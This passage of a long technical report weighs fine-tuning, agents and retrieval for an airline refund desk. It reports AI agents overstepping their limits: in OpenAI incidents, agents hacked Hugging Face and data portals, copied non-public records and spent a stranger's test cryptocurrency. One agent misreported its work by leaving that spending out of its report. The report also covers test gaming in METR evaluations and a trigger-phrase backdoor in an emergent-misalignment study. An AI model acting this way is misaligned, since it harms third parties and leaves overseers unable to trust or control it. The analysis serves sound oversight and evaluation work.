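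Betley and colleagues used control experiments to narrow down the cause of the misaligned answers. Training on secure code did not produce them, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone cannot explain the change. The effect seems to have depended on training examples in which the answer harmed a user who had not asked for flawed code. In another experiment, the model learned to write flawed code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase, and it then gave misaligned answers only when that phrase was present.

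OpenAI researchers proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They found patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to kinds of character in its training text, and one linked to toxic characters became stronger after this sort of fine-tuning. Artificially strengthening or weakening that pattern changed how often the model gave misaligned answers, which is better evidence than a correlation. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour. On this account, training strengthens a general tendency that makes all the harmful examples more likely, instead of teaching a habit that applies only to code.

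Correct refund verdicts are very different from deliberately flawed code, and nothing in these experiments suggests that ordinary fine-tuning usually has this result. An airline has more reason to be careful with old letters that talked passengers out of valid claims because, like the flawed code, they show a helper working against the person who asked for help. Whether such letters would have a similar effect is untested. Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, as *FineTuneBench* (2024) notes, citing earlier studies.

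### Why the damage is hard to see

A clerk can read a prompt to check it, and she can open a document that a retrieval system cites. Fine-tuning gives her only changed numbers to inspect. Even the small LoRA example has 65,536 of them for a single matrix, and no individual number represents the three-hour limit. When the tuned model gives a wrong verdict, she has no cited source to lead her to the training example behind it.

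The change also affects every message, including kinds that nobody thought to test. A refund test would not have found the problem in Betley's models, which gave acceptable answers to most questions. The version with a trigger phrase would have passed any test that left the phrase out.

Finding rare faults takes many test runs. If a tuned model gives an unacceptable answer 1% of the time, 100 independent runs have a 37% chance of missing the fault, and about 300 runs are needed to reduce that chance to 5%. The airline should therefore keep a fixed set of ordinary questions from outside the refund desk, including some the model ought to refuse, and run them repeatedly before and after each round of training.

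When a fault appears, the airline can give the untuned model the same input several times. If the fault never appears in those runs, the fine-tuning probably caused it. Finding which examples caused it is harder, because the airline has to remove the ones it suspects and train again, whereas it can delete a suspicious sentence from a prompt in seconds.

### When the base model changes

In a 2025 talk, written up in AI Engineer's *How to build enterprise-aware agents*, Chau Tran compared a fine-tuned model to a fork, a separate copy of a program that misses later improvements to the original. A stronger base model may come out by the time the training is finished, and the owner then has to fine-tune again to benefit from it. A change in the company's procedures can also make the training examples obsolete. Tran preferred fine-tuning for behaviour that stays the same over time and across users,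 and retrieved examples for behaviour that changes often.

The provider may also retire the base model. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of them. That gives customers three months to move their systems to another model and test them again.

OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used it have been unable to start since May 2026, and in July OpenAI barred those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027. After that, an airline that needs to replace its tuned GPT-4.1 will have to turn the task into a prompt or use another provider.

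Other large providers still offer fine-tuning in late 2026. Google Cloud supports supervised fine-tuning of its Gemini models. It also offers training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed several Amazon models and versions of Meta's Llama 3. The only Anthropic model listed was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. A buyer may therefore have to choose between prompting a newer model and fine-tuning an older one.

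An airline can avoid a forced shutdown by fine-tuning a model whose weights it can download and run itself, but it then has to maintain the servers and decide when the model is out of date. Either way, it should keep the training pairs and test claims in its own files, because it will need both for the next model. OpenAI is also closing its dashboard for such tests on 30 November 2026.

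## Letting a model choose and carry out the steps

When an airline uses a prompt, a search system or a fine-tuned model to handle a refund claim, a clerk normally has to act on the answer before the passenger gets her money. An agent can act on the answer itself. The airline gives the model a goal, such as settling the claim, and a list of tools, and the model works through the claim one tool call at a time.

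### One claim, call by call

When the run starts, the context holds the airline's instructions, a description of each tool and the passenger's message. The run might then go as follows:

1. The model requests the passenger's booking. The software looks it up and adds the result to the context: the cheapest fare, a price of 180 euros, and a departure that has moved from 9:10 to 14:10.
2. The model requests a search of the fare rules for that ticket. The software adds the rule, including the exception for changes of more than three hours.
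3. The model notes that five hours is more than three and requests a refund of 180 euros. The software pays it and adds a confirmation number.
4. The model requests an email to the passenger, and the software sends it.
5. The model writes a short closing note without a tool call, and the software ends the run.

The model chose the order of these steps. If the booking had shown an unchanged flight, the model might have looked for a second booking or asked the passenger for her flight number. The model can use the departure times in step 3 only because the software added them to the context in step 1. If a long run produces more text than the context can hold, the software has to shorten the record and may drop a detail that a later step needs.

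Developers often train models for this kind of work with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, software scores the results, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers don't have to write out the correct steps, but the score has to reflect what they want. For example, a refund agent scored on closing claims could learn to close them without settling them.

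### How one mistake leads to others

Suppose the passenger has two bookings and the model looks up the wrong one, for a flight that moved by only forty minutes. It then finds the right fare rule, works out that forty minutes is less than three hours, and sends a refusal. Every step after the first is correct given what the context contains. A clerk reading a draft might have noticed the wrong flight number, but here nobody reviews the work before the email goes out.

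An agent's actions also change the systems it works with, so repeating one can do harm that repeating a search does not. If the payment service responds too slowly, the software may report an error even though the payment went through, and a model that tries again will pay twice. The airline can prevent this by giving each claim a number and having the payment code reject a second refund under the same number.

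The model also determines when to stop. It may stop before sending the email, or write that it has issued the refund when the payment failed. Its final message is also a prediction from the context, so the airline should check the payment system to see whether the passenger received the refund.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

If each step succeeds independently with probability p and any mistake ruins the task, an agent completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the agent can therefore take ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of success falls to a chosen level s.

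| Success per step | 15 steps | 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 46% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 86% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98.5% | 90% | 693 |

People usually cite this arithmetic as a reason to doubt agents, since a model that gets each step right 99% of the time fails most tasks of 100 steps. Sinha and colleagues point out that, by the same arithmetic, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the tasks a model can manage ten times as long, even though the improvement looks tiny on a test of single steps.

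Many agents can repair some of their mistakes, so it is too pessimistic to assume that any mistake ruins the task. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs half of them, only 0.5% of steps leave a lasting error, and it completes 100 steps 61% of the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it completes them 90% of the time. Repair depends on the agent getting some sign that something went wrong. For example, a search for a mistyped booking number returns nothing, so the model can try again. The wrong booking in the earlier example looks normal, and no later step can undo an email to the passenger.

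Assuming a constant success rate can be too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on.

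To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's own answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the record had no errors, because the context had grown longer, though very large models avoided nearly all of this loss. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more new mistakes the models made, and increasing model size did not prevent this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. It resembles few-shot prompting with bad examples, since the model continues the pattern in its context, including the errors.

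Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, however, kept a stable accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training steers models toward completing the task instead of continuing the text. Another possible reason is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned afresh on each turn. Self-conditioning may therefore matter less for agents built on current reasoning models than the paper's main result suggests.

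However, these models had not necessarily recovered from the earlier errors. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number, even if it started from a wrong total. Similarly, a refund agent could look up the wrong booking, make no mistakes in its reasoning after that, and still reach the wrong decision.

Asking the models to recheck their totals helped Google's Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks used up the context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context worked better. This was possible because the task needed only the latest total. A refund agent must keep the booking details in its context, but its software could remove failed searches and abandoned drafts.

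Sinha and colleagues also read through failed runs from more realistic tests. They judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shopping site) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks simulated in text). In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. These shares are rough because readers of such a run can often disagree about which step was the mistake.

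### Measuring tasks in human time

Steps are hard to count in real work because one model may do in a single call what another does in five. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research nonprofit METR, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the agent's probability of success falls as the human time rises. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way.

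A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves, which is that agents have a constant hazard rate. This means that each minute a human would need for the task carries the same risk that the agent fails. The probability of completing a task of length t would then be 0.5^(t/T₅₀), where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes 50% of one-day tasks would complete 25% of two-day tasks.

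The model also predicts the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord thought the likely cause was that long tasks consist of many smaller ones that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. When he wrote, the best model had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which was close enough to the predicted 0.322 given the noise in the data.

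The constant-hazard model fits Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, less well. On METR's original set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's curve gave 27 minutes. An airline that relied on the prediction would have given the agent tasks more than three times too long for an 80% success rate.

METR (2026) then recalculated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. The table uses the values that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file on 6 October 2026, with the constant-hazard prediction added for comparison.

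| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes (24–109) |
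| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes (96–402) |

The new tasks narrowed the gap for Opus 4.5 without closing it. For four of the six models, the prediction lies within METR's range, so a single row is weak evidence. But all six values fall below the prediction, which suggests that agents fail on short tasks more often than the half-life model implies. The six values are not independent evidence, because the models attempted the same tasks.

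### Why short tasks fail more than a half-life predicts

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. He was persuaded by an analysis in which Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

S(t) is the probability of completing a task of length t, s sets the time scale, and k determines how the risk of failure changes during the task. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. k was below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.322^(1/0.6), or 0.15, times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that gives about 44 minutes, which is much closer to METR's figures of 27 and 49 minutes than the 93 minutes that a constant risk gives.

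The curve fits better, but the risk of failure may not fall during any single task. Mixing easy and hard tasks produces the same shape, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose the risk within each task is constant, but half the tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the other half have one of 30 minutes. An agent would complete 73% of the 30-minute tasks, 59% of the one-hour tasks and 47% of the two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant risk, an agent that completed 73% at 30 minutes would complete 54% at one hour and 29% at two hours. The mixture's average falls more slowly because the agent still completes 87% of the easy tasks at two hours, while its success rate on the hard ones drops from 50% at 30 minutes to 6%.

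In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that METR's success curves cannot separate these explanations, and uses repeated runs of the same task instead. If the risk of failure is constant, completing a task twice in separate runs is exactly as hard as completing one task that is twice as long. If the risk falls as a task goes on, the two runs are harder because the agent has to get through the risky beginning twice.

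In METR's published data, Zhao found no model for which this comparison clearly showed a falling risk. For the five strongest models in the older data, it suggested that the risk rises at some stage. In the newer data, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. A rising risk could mean that errors build up, or that as tasks get longer for people, their difficulty for agents grows even faster. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, neither of which can be confirmed from the data. Ord's newer claim is therefore unproven, and the mix of easy and hard tasks seems to me the safer explanation for the gap.

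In METR's tests, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A refund desk's response should depend on why its agent fails. If errors build up during a claim, the desk can split long claims into shorter pieces and add a check after each one. If the agent consistently fails on certain claims, such as tickets that combine two airlines, splitting them won't help much, and the desk should find those claims and send them to clerks. Running past claims through the agent several times each would show which problem the desk has.

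The choice of curve matters most at the success rates a business would want. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours, the 99% horizon is about four minutes under the constant-hazard model and 15 seconds under the Weibull curve with k at 0.6. Ord adds that METR's type of curve predicts a 99% horizon twenty times as long as the Weibull's, and that the data do not show which is right. Hamilton objects that METR's type of curve predicts almost no errors on very short tasks, whereas even the best systems still make some random ones. METR says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure a 99% horizon accurately.

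### Limits of the horizon measurements

Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The larger set has 228 tasks, but only five take 16 hours or more, Metavert reports. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 17.4 hours measured for Mythos Preview is above that limit, and its margin of error runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Time horizons have been doubling about every 129 days on METR's current fit, so further progress will be hard to measure without longer tasks.

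Cheating also makes the results harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had got around some tasks instead of solving them. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. In an earlier METR report, reviewers found that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. A scoring program had accepted all of these runs, so an automatic check on the outcome is not always enough.

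In the August version of METR's page, the latest entry in the update log was dated 8 May 2026. The page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time-horizon estimate. METR says its list is not a complete record of the most capable models.

A horizon is also of little use for predicting how agents will do on work unlike METR's tasks, which are self-contained, have clear success criteria, and suit someone new to the job. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of letting a program score it. A refund claim may take a clerk only ten minutes, but it can involve a confused message, a rule that exists only at this airline, and a passenger who changes her story. The airline can't learn from any of the horizons in the table how often an agent would settle such a claim correctly.

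### When agents go beyond the task

An agent can also complete its task by doing something nobody authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of unreleased models when a group of its agents, without being told to, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's report of 26 August, as summarised in Arab48's *خرجوا من البيئة العازلة* (2026), the models had exploited weaknesses in shared research systems, communicated through unauthorised channels, and reached other organisations' systems. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that four other public services were affected. METR published a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour and collaboration on the same day as OpenAI's report (METR, *Featured Research*).

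OpenAI then searched its records for similar cases. By late September it had notified dozens of institutions, and Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* later put the number at more than a hundred. The company expected to need months to review about 50 petabytes of data.

According to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, which draws on BBC reporting, the agents in many of these cases first looked for authorised sources of public information, and some then tried to get past websites' protections. OpenAI said that the data the agents obtained from US government sites were public. But agents also reposted data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, on another website, which OpenAI had not intended. In at least 53 cases, an agent moved an image from a ChatGPT user's activity to an outside site, although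 its task did not require this.

Other agents accessed non-public information. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI's agents had accessed non-public files on the website of the country's public health system, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI уведомява*. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, reports that OpenAI asked models to look up public data, but they broke into live systems and copied non-public records.

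In another case that Kovacs reports, a model had no funds for a coding task and spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet. The agent then left the spending out of its report, as Ofonagoro (2026) also notes in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*. The omission matters much more than the sum, because a supervisor who read only the agent's account would have seen a finished task and no sign of the payment. The airline therefore needs software that records every tool call in a log the model cannot edit.

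The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence of how an airline's refund agent would behave. It took place during a cybersecurity evaluation of unreleased models whose task involved hacking. A refund agent would not have that task and should not have the same access. The data lookups are closer to office work, because the request was harmless and the agent overstepped while trying to fulfil it. But Arab48 reports that the visits to government sites and the image transfers happened in OpenAI's research and testing environments, not in customers' use of its products.

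Nobody outside OpenAI can turn these disclosures into a rate. A hundred notified organisations would imply a much higher rate after ten thousand runs than after a billion, and the company has not finished counting. Some of the notifications may concern harmless visits. OpenAI expects some organisations to conclude that the information was meant to be public, and others to find a security flaw they want to fix.

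After the July attack, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly, restricted internet access and expanded its monitoring. It also requires human confirmation before certain actions, but concedes that these measures cannot prevent all unintended behaviour. For the airline, the simplest protection is to withhold access that the job doesn't require, such as an open internet connection.

California has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (17 November 2026). Even if the court accepts these claims, a count from testing won't show how often agents overstep when customers use them.

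## Testing the designs against each other

To find out whether an agent would settle refund claims better than a search system and a clerk, an airline has to give both designs the same claims, because it can't work this out from incident counts. It also has to run each claim several times, since two runs on the same message can end differently.

### Measures for repeated runs

Suppose a system settles a claim correctly with probability p, and each run is independent of the others. Two measures describe what happens over k runs:

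- pass@k is the probability that at least one run succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- pass^k is the probability that all of them succeed, p^k.

For a set of claims, testers average the measure over all the claims. If p is 0.9 and k is 8, pass@8 is almost 100% and pass^8 is 43%.

pass@k is useful when something can pick out the successful attempt. A programmer can run eight versions of a program through its tests and keep one that passes. A refund desk that gets five verdicts of "owed" and three of "not owed" still doesn't know which is right. pass^k is closer to what passengers experience, since it asks whether eight people with the same claim would all be treated correctly.

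Systems with the same average success can differ a great deal on repeated runs:

| System | Average success | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every claim | 90% | 43% | 0.64 |
| Always succeeds on half the claims, 80% of the time on the rest | 90% | 58% | 0.68 |
| Always succeeds on nine claims in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

The last column uses a formula that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026):

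C = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)²

T is the number of tasks, and p_t is the share of runs that succeed on task t. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. The system in the last row is the easiest to use, because it always fails on the same claims.

A high consistency score doesn't mean a system is good, since one that gets every claim wrong also scores 1. The score depends on the number of runs too. With only five runs per task, a system that succeeds half the time will score 0.2 on average instead of 0, and the system in the first row will score about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

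### Fifteen models tested as agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model as an agent on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA's 165 questions require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In the airline tasks, a simulated customer asks for a refund, a cancellation or a changed booking, and the agent succeeds only if it leaves the booking database in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

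They divide reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost about the same.
- Robustness is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its normal accuracy. The disturbances were reworded instructions, tool errors, and changes to the names and formats of the data.
- Predictability is whether the agent's confidence, which it states after each task, matches its results.
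- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule, such as refunding more than the customer paid, and how much harm this could do.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk can't use its confidence to find the failures. That takes discrimination, which means the agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide a rare but disastrous failure.

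Rabanser and colleagues found that over two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. Another possible reason is that weak models fail the same tasks every time, which counts as consistent under the formula. Rabanser and colleagues give this explanation for some of the results on GAIA's harder questions.

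Most agents handled tool errors and changed data formats well, but rewording the instruction still reduced accuracy. The loss was small for the newest models on τ-bench but large for several models on GAIA, probably because an airline request on τ-bench leads to a small set of valid tool calls however the customer words it, whereas a reworded research question on GAIA can start a completely different search.

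The agents' confidence was of little use for choosing which airline tasks to check. Calibration has improved, especially in Claude models, but all the models were overconfident on τ-bench. For most of them, keeping only the tasks with the highest confidence worked no better than choosing at random, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An agent's stated confidence is therefore a poor basis for choosing which claims a clerk at a refund desk reads.

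Newer models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. According to the paper, most violations were of low or moderate severity, though its scale is rather lenient. GPT-4o graded each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions described scores of 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposed personal data as an example, but the final measure counts those scores as medium.

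The study is also limited to two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and includes only 26 airline tasks. Running the agents at temperature zero may have made them look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. An earlier preprint miscalculated outcome consistency, so the conference version is the better source for figures. Every system in the study was an agent, so the results don't show whether a fixed workflow would have been more reliable on the same tasks.

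### Whether better models make reliability tests unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate tests because two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the table of three systems showed. They accept that a model that is always right would also be perfectly consistent, which would make separate tests redundant, but they say current models are far from that point.

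When applied to consistency, the objection is stronger than this reply suggests. Under the formula, a system with an average success rate of a must score at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.16 at 70% success, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. So as accuracy approaches 100%, consistency must rise too, and the score adds less and less information.

The objection is much weaker for safety, because accuracy doesn't limit how bad the remaining errors are. An agent that handles 99% of claims correctly might refuse a valid claim in the other 1%, or it might send 18,000 euros instead of 180. An airline that handles 400 claims a day would see about four errors daily. High accuracy on the test's wording is also weak evidence of how the agent handles a passenger who words her claim differently.

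### Agentic retrieval compared with a single search

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), three researchers at Adobe, ran a more direct comparison in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*. They tested an agentic retrieval system already in use for answering questions about product documentation. They asked it 739 questions, ten times each, and checked whether it retrieved the page marked as correct.

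The system found the right page in at least one of ten runs for 69.4% of the questions (pass@10) and in all ten runs for 50.9% (pass^10). Over all 7,390 runs, it found the right page in 61.5%.

The gap of 18.5 percentage points means that chance affected retrieval for almost one question in five. The system found the page in all ten runs for 51% of the questions and in none for 31%. If every question had had the same 61.5% chance in each run, the system would have found the page in all ten runs for fewer than 1% of them. The figures imply an outcome consistency of at least 0.82, so questions that failed every time were a bigger problem than questions that failed sometimes. Some of these failures may be harmless, because another page can contain the same answer.

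Gupta and colleagues also compared every pair of answers to the same question. A language model judged that about a quarter of the pairs, 8,092 in all, gave different answers. The researchers then looked for the first step at which the two runs differed:

| First difference between the two runs | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Number, type or content of searches | 43.9% |
| Wording of the final answer only | 18.0% |
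| Reasoning before or after a search | 17.0% |
| One run took more steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The most common single cause was the number of searches the model started in the first round, which accounted for 20.1% of the differing pairs. A programmer could hold that number constant in code, though the study did not test whether this makes the answers more consistent. Some variation would remain, because in 185 pairs the runs followed the same retrieval steps and still stated contradictory facts. For example, one answer stated that users cannot reset a certain kind of test environment, and the other stated that they can, with caution.

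Gupta and colleagues then compared the agentic system with a simpler one that searches once and answers. GPT-4o graded the answers from both.

| Measure | Single search | Agentic retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Found the right page | 61.8% | 61.5% |
| Claims that were correct | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Claims supported by the documents | 95.7% | 82.9% |
| How fully the answer covered the question | 74.4% | 97.0% |

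Letting the model choose its searches did not help it find the right page more often, but it raised the completeness of its answers by 22.6 points and lowered their groundedness by 12.8 points. After finding the right page, the agent kept searching in 89.8% of the runs, which may have helped it write fuller answers. The unsupported claims are a problem for a clerk, who can't check them against the retrieved text. GPT-4o graded the answers, and nobody compared its grades with human ones, so the size of both differences is uncertain.

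Gupta and colleagues don't say whether they ran the single-search system repeatedly, and they report no any-run or every-run result for it, so the study doesn't show that agentic retrieval is less consistent. A fixed search with an unchanged query should return the same pages each time. If theirs did, we can infer that it would have found the right page in every run for about 61.8% of the questions, a large advantage over the agent's 50.9%. Even with identical pages, the single-search system's written answers could vary.

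### Routing, rewriting and reranking

*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a fixed system made stronger by extra steps, each addressing a known weakness of retrieval. The fixed system could check whether a question needed a search, rewrite the question as a passage that might answer it, search, and rerank the results. The agent's only tool was search. The tests used four collections: financial questions, general questions, factual claims to verify, and posts about English grammar.

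The agent was slightly better than the fixed system at deciding when to search in the two specialised collections, but much worse on factual claims. On a scale of 0 to 100, where 100 means no mistakes, the agent scored 98.8 on finance and 99.8 on grammar, while the fixed system scored 95.7 and 96.6. On factual claims, the agent scored 64.6 and the fixed system 87.9.

Ferrazzi and colleagues explain the low score by saying that the agent often searched when it shouldn't have. Their own table suggests the opposite. The score is F1, which combines recall, R, with precision, P:

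F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall is the share of questions needing a search for which the system searched, and precision is the share of its searches that were needed. The agent's recall was 49.3%, and its F1 of 64.6% implies a precision of about 94%. Since the test had equal numbers of both kinds of question, the agent searched for about 49 of every 100 questions that needed it and only 3 of every 100 that didn't. Its main error was skipping needed searches, perhaps because the claims came from Wikipedia and the model treated its existing knowledge as sufficient. The paper's text gives the gap between the systems as 28.8 points, but its table gives 23.3.

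This correction changes the advice for an airline. An agent that searches too often wastes money, but one that skips the search may apply a fare rule from its training data. The airline can prevent this by having code look up the fare rule before the model processes any claim.

Rewriting the questions produced mixed results. Ferrazzi and colleagues scored how high the right documents ranked in the search results, again out of 100.

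| Collection | No rewriting | Fixed rewriting | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 45.3 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| General questions | 43.7 | 43.9 | 51.7 |
| Factual claims | 66.2 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| Grammar posts | 45.8 | 42.8 | 44.3 |

The agent had the best average, and Ferrazzi and colleagues conclude that rewriting the question generally helps. But on both specialised collections, searching with the original question worked best. An airline's rulebook is also a specialised collection, so the refund desk should test its search without rewriting before it pays for an extra model call.

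Reranking gave the fixed system an advantage. With rewriting and reranking, it averaged 49.5 on finance and grammar, compared with 45.5 for a plain search and 43.9 for the agent. The agent could search again if the first results looked poor, but it did so only 10% of the time, and when it did, about half the documents stayed the same. Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest that adding a reranker to the agent's search tool might close much of this gap, but they did not test it.

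When both systems used the largest of four models, another language model judged 95.5% of the fixed system's answers to the financial questions correct and 91.8% of the agent's. The fixed system also led with the two middle-sized models, while the agent led with the smallest, 58.4% to 51.4%. The agent used on average 2.7 times as many input tokens as the fixed system on finance and 3.6 times as many on grammar, and took about one and a half times as long. The agent had a single tool and at most three rounds, so these results are weak evidence about agents that do more than search.

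### Tool calls chosen from a list

An agent can also invent a detail in a tool call, such as a refund amount. In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) tried to prevent this by never letting the model write text. Code turns each tool call into multiple-choice questions, such as which tool to use or which number in the request belongs in which field. A model built to choose between options then gives a probability for each one. If the request lacks a required value, the code asks the user for it.

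Tzanis and Klontzas tested six such systems on 157 tools for medical imaging and biomedical research, and compared them with nine ordinary language models, each with reasoning on and off. On 1,952 requests, the best of their systems picked the right tool, or correctly declined, 97.0% of the time, and the best ordinary model did so 95.2% of the time. The best results for getting the whole request right were 93.9% for their systems and 91.3% for the ordinary models. None of their systems' calls contained an invented value, while 5.5% to 19.7% of the ordinary models' calls did.

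The systems invented no values because they could only choose from options that the code offered, and the test counted every offered option as legitimate. They could still choose the wrong option, and in a few cases they filled a missing field with a number that the user had written for another purpose. At a refund desk, the code could copy the old and new departure times correctly, but the model could still put them in the wrong fields.

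The comparison also put the ordinary models at a disadvantage. They received no system prompt and had only one attempt, and the test scored only their first call. The gap was widest on 174 requests with a missing value, where the new systems were right 86.2% to 93.7% of the time and the ordinary models at most 5.7%. A system had to select the right tool and leave the missing field empty, so an ordinary model that asked for the value counted as wrong, although a user would probably want it to ask. More worryingly, the most accurate ordinary model filled in an invented value in 27.6% of these requests.

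Tzanis and Klontzas wrote most of the test requests themselves, and the 123 they took from published studies came from their own earlier systems. All the ordinary models could run on a single graphics card, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models. The underlying idea is still useful and doesn't require their software. For example, an airline can have code calculate the refund from the booking and let the model choose only whether to pay the claim, refuse it or pass it to a clerk.

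### Long searches and code repair

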